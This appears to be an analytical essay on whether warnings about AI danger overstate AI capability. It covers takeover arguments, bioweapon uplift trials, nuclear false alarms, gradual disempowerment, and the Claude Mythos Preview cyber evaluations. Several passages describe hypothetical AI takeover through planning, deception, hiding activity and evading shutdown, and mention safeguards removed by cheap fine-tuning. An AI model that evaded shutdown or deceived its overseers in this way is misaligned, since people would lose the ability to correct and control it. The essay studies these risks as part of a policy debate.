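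Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but not an overwhelmingly likely outcome. Ball is more dismissive of takeover, but he strongly suspects that people will build machines smarter than themselves within a decade, which is a larger claim about AI's ability than Karnofsky's argument requires. So someone can expect AI to become very capable and still reject the warning, and Gary Marcus warns about AI despite his low opinion of it.

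### Whether the AI must really want anything

Richard Seymour objects to takeover warnings on other grounds, arguing in Jacobin that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He describes it as a fixed mathematical function, with no inner life and no continuous existence between uses. Researchers may say it has a goal because this helps them predict what it will do, but in his view the "goal" is only a regularity in its output. He says warners then treat this regularity as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as avoiding shutdown and gathering resources. On this view, takeover warnings exaggerate what AI is by crediting it with a will.

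Carlsmith anticipated something like this. People dispute whether even humans really act by consulting a model of the world and choosing whatever serves their objectives. He cares whether a system does something "close enough" to this for us to predict its behaviour as if it did. A chess program may want nothing, but if you play as though it weren't trying to win, you will lose. Similarly, if an AI system found a way around every attempt to switch it off, people would have lost control of it whether or not it wanted to stay on.

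This answers the complaint about inner life, so a takeover warning doesn't commit the warner to conscious machines. But it doesn't show that any AI system will behave this way. Seymour accepts that talk of goals predicts behaviour well "in a range of tested circumstances", but a takeover would involve circumstances that nobody has tested. Grace imagines household robots that work like a very elaborate thermostat, with a huge number of rules of the form "if this happens, do that". They could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a new way to keep it tidy, let alone seeking power over its owner. Carlsmith also excludes a system that only writes plans when asked, since it doesn't use them to pursue anything.

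So the warner has to claim that future systems will pursue objectives flexibly, including by means nobody gave them. This is a claim about capability, and Seymour can fairly ask for evidence.

### What a takeover warning commits the warner to

People could make a takeover easier by giving AI more power in advance. A system that already ran an army would need much less skill than one confined to a laboratory. But it would still have to keep control when people tried to take it back, because a reversible loss of control would not be a takeover. Unless people had gradually lost the ability to resist, keeping control would take planning, and probably persuasion and deception too.

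For takeovers, the critics are largely right about premise 2. They are wrong only if "very capable" means that each system must be more intelligent than any human. Even Karnofsky's version assumes AI that can do any job a person can do remotely, in hundreds of millions of copies that cooperate and hide what they are doing. Cal Newport thinks the necessary technology is many innovations away, and Seymour denies that language models have goals to pursue, so both would reject these assumptions. A warner therefore can't call the claim modest just because it leaves out the word "superintelligence".

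Even if an AI could take over without superhuman ability, it doesn't follow that the AI now on sale could. When Carlsmith published his argument in 2021, he wrote that he thought the AI systems of the day lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. Karnofsky set his example around 2036 and noted that a later date would only make his numbers larger. Neither needed to claim that any existing product was highly capable. A warner has to defend a view of today's AI only if they add the trajectory premise, for example by saying that such systems will arrive by 2030.

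## Catastrophes that need no superhuman system

Premise 2 (that only a very capable system could cause great harm) is largely right about takeovers, but AI could help to bring about a catastrophe without taking over anything. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe two ways AI might lead to human extinction. The first is that AI pursues goals that conflict with ours. The second is accident or misuse, such as someone using AI to make a biological weapon. They note that the two rest on different assumptions about what AI can do. Stories of rogue AI typically assume artificial general intelligence or even superintelligence, while a terrorist might get help from a language model that is nowhere near either.

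A catastrophe might also build up slowly, as people hand over more and more of their work and decisions to many separate systems. Misuse, accidents and gradual loss of control all require some AI ability, but the kind and amount differ.

### Helping somebody else do harm

Someone who warns about misuse has to claim only that AI makes an attacker more likely to succeed. Researchers call this *uplift*, and a system can provide some without being very capable. A ten-year-old who keeps watch at the corner gives a burglar uplift. But a catastrophe also requires somebody who wants to kill a great many people, gets hold of materials and equipment, has the skill to use them and avoids getting caught. The weapon must then work, and do its damage before anybody can stop it.

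The best objection to these warnings is that attackers are short of laboratory skill rather than information. Anyone can read a great deal about biology online, but laboratory work takes practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models can make up for a lack of practice. Over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that modelled the making of a virus. Four of the 77 who could use language models as well as the internet completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent).

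The models may still have helped a little. Participants who had them tended to get further through the steps. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that these participants were about 1.4 times as likely as the other group to succeed at a typical task. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made no difference or even made success less likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

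This is good evidence for the objection, but it doesn't settle the matter. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers supplied the materials, so the trial can't show whether AI would help someone obtain them. It also tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as an estimate of the worst newer models could do.

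People who warned in 2025 that chatbots would give novices a lot of help seem to have overestimated the models, but an overestimate is inflated, in the sense used here, only if it goes beyond the evidence available at the time. They had some evidence, since leading models were already beating experts on tests of biological knowledge. Specialists and people with a strong record in forecasting agreed with them, predicting before the results came out that 27 percent of participants with language models would complete the core sequence, against 12 percent without. Now that the results are out, it is inflated to claim that those same models could turn a beginner into a virologist.

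Warnings about misuse can describe a model's abilities more precisely than warnings about superintelligence usually do. Suppose a company reports that its model could save a trained chemist some time in making a known poison, but couldn't help anyone invent a new one. Outsiders can ask for evidence of both claims. A critic who summarises the report as "our model can make chemical weapons" overstates what the company said. The company still has to support its narrower claim, because the warning would be false if the model saved chemists no time.

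A small increase in each person's chance of making a weapon can matter if enough people try. Suppose 1,000 people try, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success. On average, one succeeds. If AI makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the average rises to 1.4. If the prospect of AI's help also leads five times as many people to try, it rises to 7. (These numbers are invented, except for the factor of 1.4.) Swoboda and colleagues describe a similar worry, that AI greatly increases the number of potential attackers by giving more people access to expert knowledge.

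The average in this example would rise from 1 to 5 even if AI gave no help and people only believed it would, so the harm doesn't depend on AI being capable. A warning that exaggerates what AI can do for terrorists might therefore add to the danger it describes, which is a reason to be careful with such warnings.

### Putting a poor system in the wrong place

An accident requires even less ability than misuse, provided that people have given the system enough power for a single mistake to cause a catastrophe.

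The clearest examples involve nuclear weapons. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command showed a large Soviet missile attack because a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, because its satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

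Neither system was AI in the modern sense, and both had failed at their one task. One had reported a drill as a real attack, and the other had reported sunlight as missiles. Someone who warned in 1984 that such a system might start a nuclear war would have been complaining that it worked badly, and nobody would have thought the warning promoted the system.

But the best objection to such warnings is that people caught the mistakes in these incidents. Governments had put people between the alarm and the launch, and they have every reason to keep them there. How reassuring this is depends on how many false alarms there are and how often people fail to catch one. To use invented numbers again, if people let through one false alarm in 100, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. If they let through one in 10,000, it is about half a percent. Replacing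 the officer with a program, or giving him two minutes to decide instead of ten, could raise the failure rate without making any machine more capable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who rejected the pause letter's picture of AI, emphasize the difference between capability and power in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They propose replacing talk of intelligence with two "distinct underlying concepts, capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). In an interview quoted in *ai normal technology* (2025), Narayanan said that a system's power depends on both the system and its surroundings, and that people control those surroundings. Kapoor similarly said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems have power in the real world only if people and institutions choose to give it to them.

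Narayanan and Kapoor use this distinction to argue against fear of superintelligence. If ability doesn't bring power by itself, people could build very able machines and stay in charge of them. But if power comes from the choices of people and institutions, they can also give it to a machine that is not able at all. So somebody who warns about AI in nuclear command can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about where power comes from, and disagree only about how wisely people will hand it out. A warning about delegated power also fits what Bareis and colleagues ask for. They are scornful of most predictions of existential risk, and want less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how people build AI into society.

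Swoboda and colleagues discuss a related argument, that humanity will pass several checkpoints before AI can destroy it and could stop at any of them. People could decline to build a dangerous system, refuse it access to weapons, or switch it off. Their main reply about the later checkpoints is that a superintelligence would probably find ways around them, by manipulating people or acquiring resources for itself. Someone warning about a poor system, such as a faulty missile detector, can't use this reply, because the system can't do those things. They have to argue instead that people will fail to stop at the checkpoints because they are in a hurry, want to save money or trust the system too much, or that the damage will be done before anyone can switch it off. That is often easier to believe than a scenario in which a machine schemes against people, and the evidence for it comes from the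 history of governments and armies.

### Losing control a little at a time

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the debate has focused too much on sudden disasters. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024) contrasts a *decisive* risk, such as a superintelligence that abruptly wipes us out, with an *accumulative* one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

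Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it very hard for people to agree on facts. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Constant surveillance has made people afraid to speak, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this would end civilisation by itself. But then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, and already unstable financial markets collapse. People who no longer trust the news or their governments riot instead of cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

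Each problem makes the others harder to fix. A country can cope with a blackout if people believe official announcements, or with a wave of false news if the power stays on, but the two together are harder to handle. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a major total.

Much of the scenario needs only moderately able systems, such as programs that make convincing videos or watch people through cameras. Other parts need more capable AI that can replace nearly two workers in five, maintain itself, and help laboratories with minimal expertise develop deadlier pathogens. Kasirzadeh doesn't say which of these capabilities the collapse could happen without. Her argument probably holds if one or two are missing, since it depends on disruptions adding up, not on any one of them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI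 Risks* (2025) seems to reflect this uncertainty, since it classifies the competence involved in gradual loss of control as "variable".

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a gradual loss of human influence that may involve no sudden disaster. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well largely because they depend on people to run them. If AI takes over that work, these institutions will no longer depend on people and may stop serving human interests.

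In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumers do about 70 percent of the spending. Because firms need workers, most people have money to spend, which gives firms a reason to make what people want. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink, and firms have less reason to make things for people. This can happen without any firm wanting it, because a firm that insists on having people check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Workers also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers another reason to automate.

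Kulveit and colleagues apply an idea from biology to culture. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology going without healthy followers. A small example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Newspapers wrote about Sydney, their stories entered the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like it. Kulveit and colleagues say that Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

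Finally, states need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Governments that rely on oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens tend to be less answerable to them, and the same might happen to a government that relied on taxes from AI companies. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government that automates its security forces no longer faces that risk.

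Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a healthy state rescued a failing economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, the problem would move from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the state for their living, but it would no longer depend on them for revenue, so they would have to trust it to keep paying.

This account drops some of the most disputed claims in takeover warnings. The AI systems need no secret plan or desire for power, so Richard Seymour's objection that language models have no goals doesn't apply. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked. But Kulveit and colleagues assume "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions". A machine can be competitive without being superhuman. For example, a translation program that is slightly worse than a good translator but costs a hundredth as much may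 get nearly all the work. Still, AI that can replace people in almost every job, including governing and policing, is far more capable than the moderately able systems that the word "gradual" suggests. Its abilities would be close to those of Holden Karnofsky's AI copies, which could do any job that a person can do remotely.

### Whether people would stand by

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, makes the best objection to both accounts. He argues that they describe only feedback that makes things worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, argued over them and organised against them, so a trend that looks steady on a graph may reverse.

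The charge is a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, voting and regulation, and argue that these lose their force as firms and governments come to need people less. Kasirzadeh also allows for temporary recoveries during the decline. But Jedlička is right that resistance gets too little attention, and its effect depends on when it happens. A general strike can still bring a country to a halt when AI has replaced a tenth of the workforce, but may achieve nothing when it has replaced nine tenths. So the gradual accounts hold only if people notice too late, or notice in time and can't agree on what to do. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to fear this, such as competition between countries, but anyone who repeats their warning has to defend a forecast about politics as well as one about technology.

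Jedlička adds that the expectation of advanced AI may itself cause great disruption. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. For example, a government might start a war by attacking a rival's data centres because it believes that the rival is about to build a superintelligence. If that belief were false, the war would result largely from exaggeration and not from anything AI could do, so a critic of hype has as much reason as anyone to give this warning.

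Narayanan and Kapoor propose dealing with dangers that nobody can predict by making society better at adapting to them, an approach they call resilience. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that they should have made clear that resilience is important for diffuse risks as well as potentially catastrophic ones. It would help against gradual dangers even if the accounts of those dangers were wrong in every detail. It works less well if Kulveit and colleagues are right that the institutions we rely on to adapt are the ones that stop serving us.

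### The argument from human frailty

All these routes depend heavily on human weakness, and some sceptics think this makes talk of superintelligence unnecessary. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, for example, has blamed many of the risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this line of thought as the argument from human frailty, where frailty covers ignorance, carelessness and vice, in groups as well as individuals. In outline, it runs:

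- AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
- People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the relevant kinds of frailty.
- They have good reasons to do that anyway.
- So there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the opening claim because several groups of researchers might each act sensibly, without knowing of one another, and produce something dangerous when their results come together. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is also a form of frailty, but by that definition every harm from any technology comes from frailty, and the claim is no longer useful for deciding what to do.

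They also question the conclusion, because people may have to study the scenarios that the argument tells them to neglect in order to find out which human weaknesses matter most. Some weaknesses may also be impossible to fix. Every house fire needs oxygen, but it is easier to remove petrol from the garage than to pump the air out of the house. Similarly, it might be easier to hold back a dangerous AI system than to make everybody who could use it wise.

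As Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge, the argument is right that many serious risks from AI would shrink if people dealt with familiar human failings. It also counts against premise 2. To deflate claims about superintelligence, its supporters argue that AI of modest ability can do serious harm in careless or malicious hands. They go wrong only if they infer that ability makes no difference, since the same carelessness or malice can do more harm with a more capable system.

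### Catastrophe or extinction

So far, "catastrophe" has covered anything from a terrible epidemic to the end of humanity. A critic could grant that weak systems might kill millions of people and still hold that only a very capable one could kill everybody.

This has considerable merit in the case of misuse. Plagues have killed large fractions of whole continents without ending the species, so help with a known disease probably wouldn't be enough. Swoboda and colleagues mention that AI could help create pathogens deadlier, more transmissible and harder to treat than any in nature. A model that could design one by itself would have an extraordinary ability, even if it was useless at everything else. But how capable the model must be depends on whom it helps. If a government laboratory was already close to making such a pathogen, a model might need to supply only the last small step. An extinction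 warning about misuse therefore usually implies either very able AI or very able attackers, and the warner ought to say which.

Delegated power is the harder case for the critic. A false alarm can do as much damage as the weapons it triggers, however crude the system that raised it. People disagree about whether a full nuclear war could kill everyone or whether some would survive the famine that followed. If it could kill everyone, then a system no better than the one that mistook sunlight for missiles could in principle cause extinction, and premise 2 is false even for the worst harm. If it couldn't, the warner has to assume a deadlier weapon, but doesn't have to assume a more capable system.

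Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how Covid-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. That is a reason to think a collapse could reach every country, but not that nobody would recover from it. Since most economies did recover from the pandemic, the example may even be evidence that some would. Kulveit and colleagues describe a more direct route to extinction. In their extreme case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford to live. But that requires AI to dominate the economy, so it depends on their large claim about AI's abilities.

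Part of the dispute is about what "existential risk" means. Swoboda and colleagues take it to mean the risk of extinction, because people mostly use it that way when they talk about AI. Kasirzadeh also counts a permanent collapse, and Kulveit and colleagues count a future in which people live comfortably but have lost all say over it. Someone who calls AI an existential risk in either of these wider senses hasn't said that it might kill everyone, so a critic must find out what the warner fears before inferring from the warning a claim that AI has some great ability.

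Premise 2 therefore becomes more plausible as the harm gets worse, though it never becomes a safe rule. It is false of harms on the scale of MIDAS, the algorithm that wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. It is also false of disasters that kill millions, if a false alarm could start a nuclear war. For extinction it is a reasonable guess, with nuclear war as a possible exception. Jacob Coxon named superintelligence, so his warning requires no guess. The 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety mentions extinction but not how it would happen. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton signed it, and Swoboda and colleagues cite him for the worry that a rogue political actor might misuse AI. Someone with that worry could have signed the statement while believing that AI would never be as intelligent as the person using it.

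## Whether a dangerous ability is also a sellable one

A warning about AI danger advertises AI only if somebody would pay for the ability that makes it dangerous. People will buy a dog that attacks burglars but not one that attacks its owner, though both are equally frightening. A warning can likewise make a large claim about what AI can do and still be useless as an advertisement.

Critics usually assume *dual-use symmetry*, the claim that an ability to do harm is the same ability as one that buyers want. In *The AI Mythos*, Naureckas (2026) presents the industry's pitch as a boast that if its products can destroy the world, you should "imagine what we can do for your hedge fund". Serazio's line about work emails depends on the same assumption.

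### Quantum mechanics and the bomb

The physicist Michael Nielsen makes the strongest argument for this symmetry. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, he writes that "Deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use". His example is quantum mechanics, which helped lead to semiconductors, new materials and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. He argues that people couldn't have had those benefits without the bad consequences. He expects that an AI system powerful enough to discover very helpful truths will also discover related dangerous ones.

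Nielsen doubts that developers can keep dangerous abilities separate from sellable ones for long. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, but armies, companies and open-source programmers disagree about which truths an AI system should refuse to reveal. Safeguards can also be cheap to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

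Nielsen is writing about systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task, and he explicitly excludes today's chatbots. The critics have a good case about these systems, because a machine with a deep understanding of physics and biology would be worth a fortune.

But he argues that anything that understands the world well enough to bring great benefits could also do great harm. The critics need the converse, that anything able to do great harm could also bring great benefits, which doesn't follow. A lorry with no brakes, for example, can run somebody over but isn't fit to deliver a piano.

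One of Nielsen's examples shows that a dangerous ability may not be a sellable one. In the 2000s, researchers accidentally engineered a mousepox virus that killed every mouse vaccinated against the disease. Nobody would infer from the accident that they could have made a better vaccine. Nielsen also points out that relatively simple weapons can be very hard to defend against. Making such a weapon may therefore take much less knowledge than stopping it, and most buyers would want the knowledge to stop it.

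### Where harm and value come apart

Dangers from AI fall into three groups. Sometimes the harmful ability and the valuable one are the same, sometimes they overlap, and sometimes the danger is a defect or side effect that no buyer wants.

Finding flaws in software is the clearest case of a single ability with two uses. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a way of using it. A program's owner and a criminal both want to know where the vulnerabilities are. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same improvements made Anthropic's new model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

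A model can be much better at one of these two skills than the other. A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, which is what an honest owner would choose. Owners have some use for exploits too, because a working exploit proves that a vulnerability is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that skill at exploits partly explains why the newer model raises fewer false alarms.

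In drug discovery, dangerous and sellable abilities partly overlap. "Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery" (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, reports that they took a model for finding medicines and used it to look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them. Predicting which molecules are toxic is valuable to a drug company because it wants to avoid them. But a medicine also has to treat a disease and reach the right part of the body, so a model could be good at proposing poisons and poor at proposing medicines.

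The third group includes fabrication, disobedience and pollution. Warning about these dangers gives nobody a reason to buy AI. Customers don't pay extra for a chatbot that invents its sources. Marx considers the environmental damage done by AI companies a greater threat than rogue AI, and a gas-fired data centre emits the same amount of carbon whether the model's answers are good or bad.

Disobedience is the hardest of these to classify. An AI system may have to plan and solve problems to evade its owner's control, and buyers want both abilities. But the disobedience itself makes the system worth less to them. Jacob Coxon's superintelligence would surely be able to handle some work emails. A takeover warning implies that it might not keep doing what its owner asked, and an employer would care about that too.

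### One success in fifty tries

A system that can do great harm may also be too unreliable to do your work. An attacker may need only one success and can tolerate the failures, whereas an employer usually needs the work done properly nearly every time.

Suppose an AI system succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts to break into a computer. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 50 tries is

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5 percent.

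Now suppose an office job has ten steps, all of which must go right, and a system gets each step right 90 percent of the time. The chance that it completes the job is

0.9^10 ≈ 35 percent.

A system that succeeds at a harmful task only one time in ten can still be almost certain to do harm eventually if it can keep trying. But a system that gets each step of a job right nine times out of ten will spoil about two in three jobs that require ten correct steps in a row.

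Both calculations assume independence, meaning that the result of one try or step doesn't affect the chances of the next. This assumption fails if the 10 percent is an average over different computers, where the system always breaks into one in ten and never into the others. Fifty tries at the same computer would then be no better than one. Failed tries may also alert the owner, who can block later ones.

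The calculation for the office job can also be wrong. If the system gets every step of an easy job right and every step of a hard one wrong, it may complete close to 90 percent of jobs. Retries also help, as they did with the ten-step takeover. One independent retry for each failed step would raise the chance of finishing the job to about 90 percent.

Some honest work is also worth doing even if most attempts fail. Carlini and colleagues ran their model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The most serious vulnerability they found was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. The whole search cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. A company, like a criminal, can afford hundreds of useless runs to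 get a result like that.

But some harms require a long series of successes. An AI takeover is probably one of them, so a system that could carry one out would probably be reliable enough for office work. The answer in each case depends on whether failed attempts have little consequence and whether somebody can recognise a success.

The same issue affects published test scores. Some of the cybersecurity tests that Epoch AI collected count a task as solved if the model succeeds in any one of 8 or 16 tries. If tries were independent, a model with a 10 percent chance of solving each task on a single try would score about 57 percent with 8 tries and 81 percent with 16. That score indicates what a patient attacker could do, but an employer who took it as a measure of reliability would greatly overestimate the model.

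### The decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said that it would not make it generally available. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes the reason Anthropic gave, a "large increase in capabilities". Anthropic explicitly made a capability claim in its warning, so the dispute is about premise 4, whether the evidence supported the claim.

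Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could find and fix vulnerabilities in important software before similar models became widely available. The launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic offered participants $100 million in usage credits. Carlini and colleagues expect models like this one to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers might have the advantage at first.

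They wrote that the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. In one experiment, they gave Mythos Preview vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a working exploit by the next morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues later said in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that this skill was one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

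Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, and describing them publicly would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic fingerprints of several unpublished findings so that, after releasing the details, they could prove that Anthropic already had them when it published the fingerprints. The fingerprints do not show whether the vulnerabilities are serious.

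Some independent experts accepted the decision. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (Willison 2026). Others suspected a sales pitch. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on a podcast (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so Altman had his own reasons to play the model down.

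The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that such warnings were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", which distracted people from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026)). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected more specifically that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates, and that withholding the model stopped experts from testing the company's claims (AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*). False-positive rates matter because a tool that flags every line of code as dangerous will find every vulnerability but be useless.

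### What outsiders found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did get access to Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company's network that has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

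If the steps were independent and equally hard, completing all 32 in three attempts out of ten would require about 96 percent reliability at each. So this result is evidence of the kind of reliability buyers want, at least for this type of work. An attacker might need much less reliability, because ten independent tries with a 30 percent chance each would produce at least one success 97 percent of the time.

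But AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, a clumsy first attempt might alert defenders, who would then stop the next nine. AISI said it couldn't be sure the model would be able to attack a well-defended system.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be chance, but success on the second simulation is further evidence that the newer version was better.

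The most damaging independent test was on curl, a data-transfer program that runs on phones, cars and televisions worldwide. Its lead developer accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview, but eventually had someone else run the model on curl's code and send him a report. He writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, his team judged one to be a real vulnerability of low severity, three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug.

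He concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing", because he saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier AI tools had. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that this made the comparison unfair to Mythos Preview, since the earlier tools had already found the easier mistakes, and that the model might do better on other software. The report also described about 20 bugs that weren't vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives.

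The rate of real vulnerabilities was higher in other software. According to later Anthropic figures relayed by the critic Davi Ottenheimer, the model had reported 23,019 findings. People had checked 1,752 of them and judged 90.6 percent, or nearly 1,600, to be real. This partly answers Khlaaf's question about false positives. But the checked findings seem to have come from those the model rated as serious, so the rate may not hold for the other 21,000.

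### How much of the claim was inflated

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to make exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview.

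The evidence about finding vulnerabilities was less clear. After the announcement, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by twenty-one notable organisations rose to 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also given companies up to $100 million in credits to spend on looking for vulnerabilities, so the rise could have come from more searching rather than a better model. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview was very capable at this task, but that earlier models had been too.

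Anthropic's claim about exploits was not inflated. The Firefox results supported it in April, and independent tests did so later. The claim of a leap in finding vulnerabilities had weaker support, and curl's developer had good reason to doubt it. Khlaaf was also right that a claim of improvement needs a comparison with other tools. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* went further and suggested that the model might be better understood as Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of tests. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's results, in which the two models differed by six steps in a long simulated attack.

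Curl's developer wrote that all modern AI models are good at finding security flaws, and that anyone with some time and a willingness to experiment can now use them to do so. If he is right, Anthropic exaggerated the difference between its model and its rivals', but attackers already had access to much of the ability it was warning about. That would make the danger more widespread and give customers less reason to choose Anthropic.

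The case also supports fairly well the idea that a dangerous ability is a sellable one. Software companies wanted the same ability that made the model dangerous, and Anthropic let selected companies use it. However, a company can sell a model without selling everything the model can do. According to mythos.one, Anthropic released a public version called Claude Fable 5 in June, which passes high-risk requests to an older model, while trusted partners got Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. The public version's safeguards probably also inconvenience honest customers who want to test their own software.

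### GPT-2 and the harm that didn't come

Critics of the Mythos decision often mention GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce misleading text, so it released a small version first, then larger ones, and the full model in November. The Straits Times column *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* treats this as an early example of the same sales technique. The columnist writes that "nothing happened" when OpenAI eventually released the model, except that people became more curious about what the company was building.

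The lack of obvious harm is evidence that OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, although the gradual release might have prevented some harm. It isn't evidence that OpenAI overestimated what the model could do. Once the full model was out, anyone could run it and see that it wrote passable paragraphs but often drifted off topic. A forecast of danger also depends on what people will do with a model, and they may have had little use for GPT-2, since anyone who wanted to spread false stories could already write them.

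Anthropic claimed much greater capability for Mythos Preview than OpenAI had for GPT-2, and the public could not check the claim when Anthropic announced it. AISI's tests are therefore much better evidence of whether Mythos Preview could break into a network than GPT-2's failure to cause a disaster. GPT-2 is more useful as a counterexample to dual-use symmetry, the idea that a dangerous ability is also a sellable one. Passable paragraphs that wander off the subject might be good enough for spam, which can be worthwhile if a million messages bring a few replies, but few businesses would have sent them to their customers. OpenAI gave GPT-2 away, so its warning did not sell the model itself.

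## Whether people who warn cannot avoid advertising

A warning that sells no product, like OpenAI's about GPT-2, may still interest people in the company. It can do this even if it is entirely true and makes no claim about how capable any system is. So a critic could drop the claim that warners say AI is powerful and argue instead that they advertise it whether they mean to or not. Prospect comes close to this argument when it treats both boosters and doomers as heralds of AI's power, since the doomers presumably don't want to promote AI.

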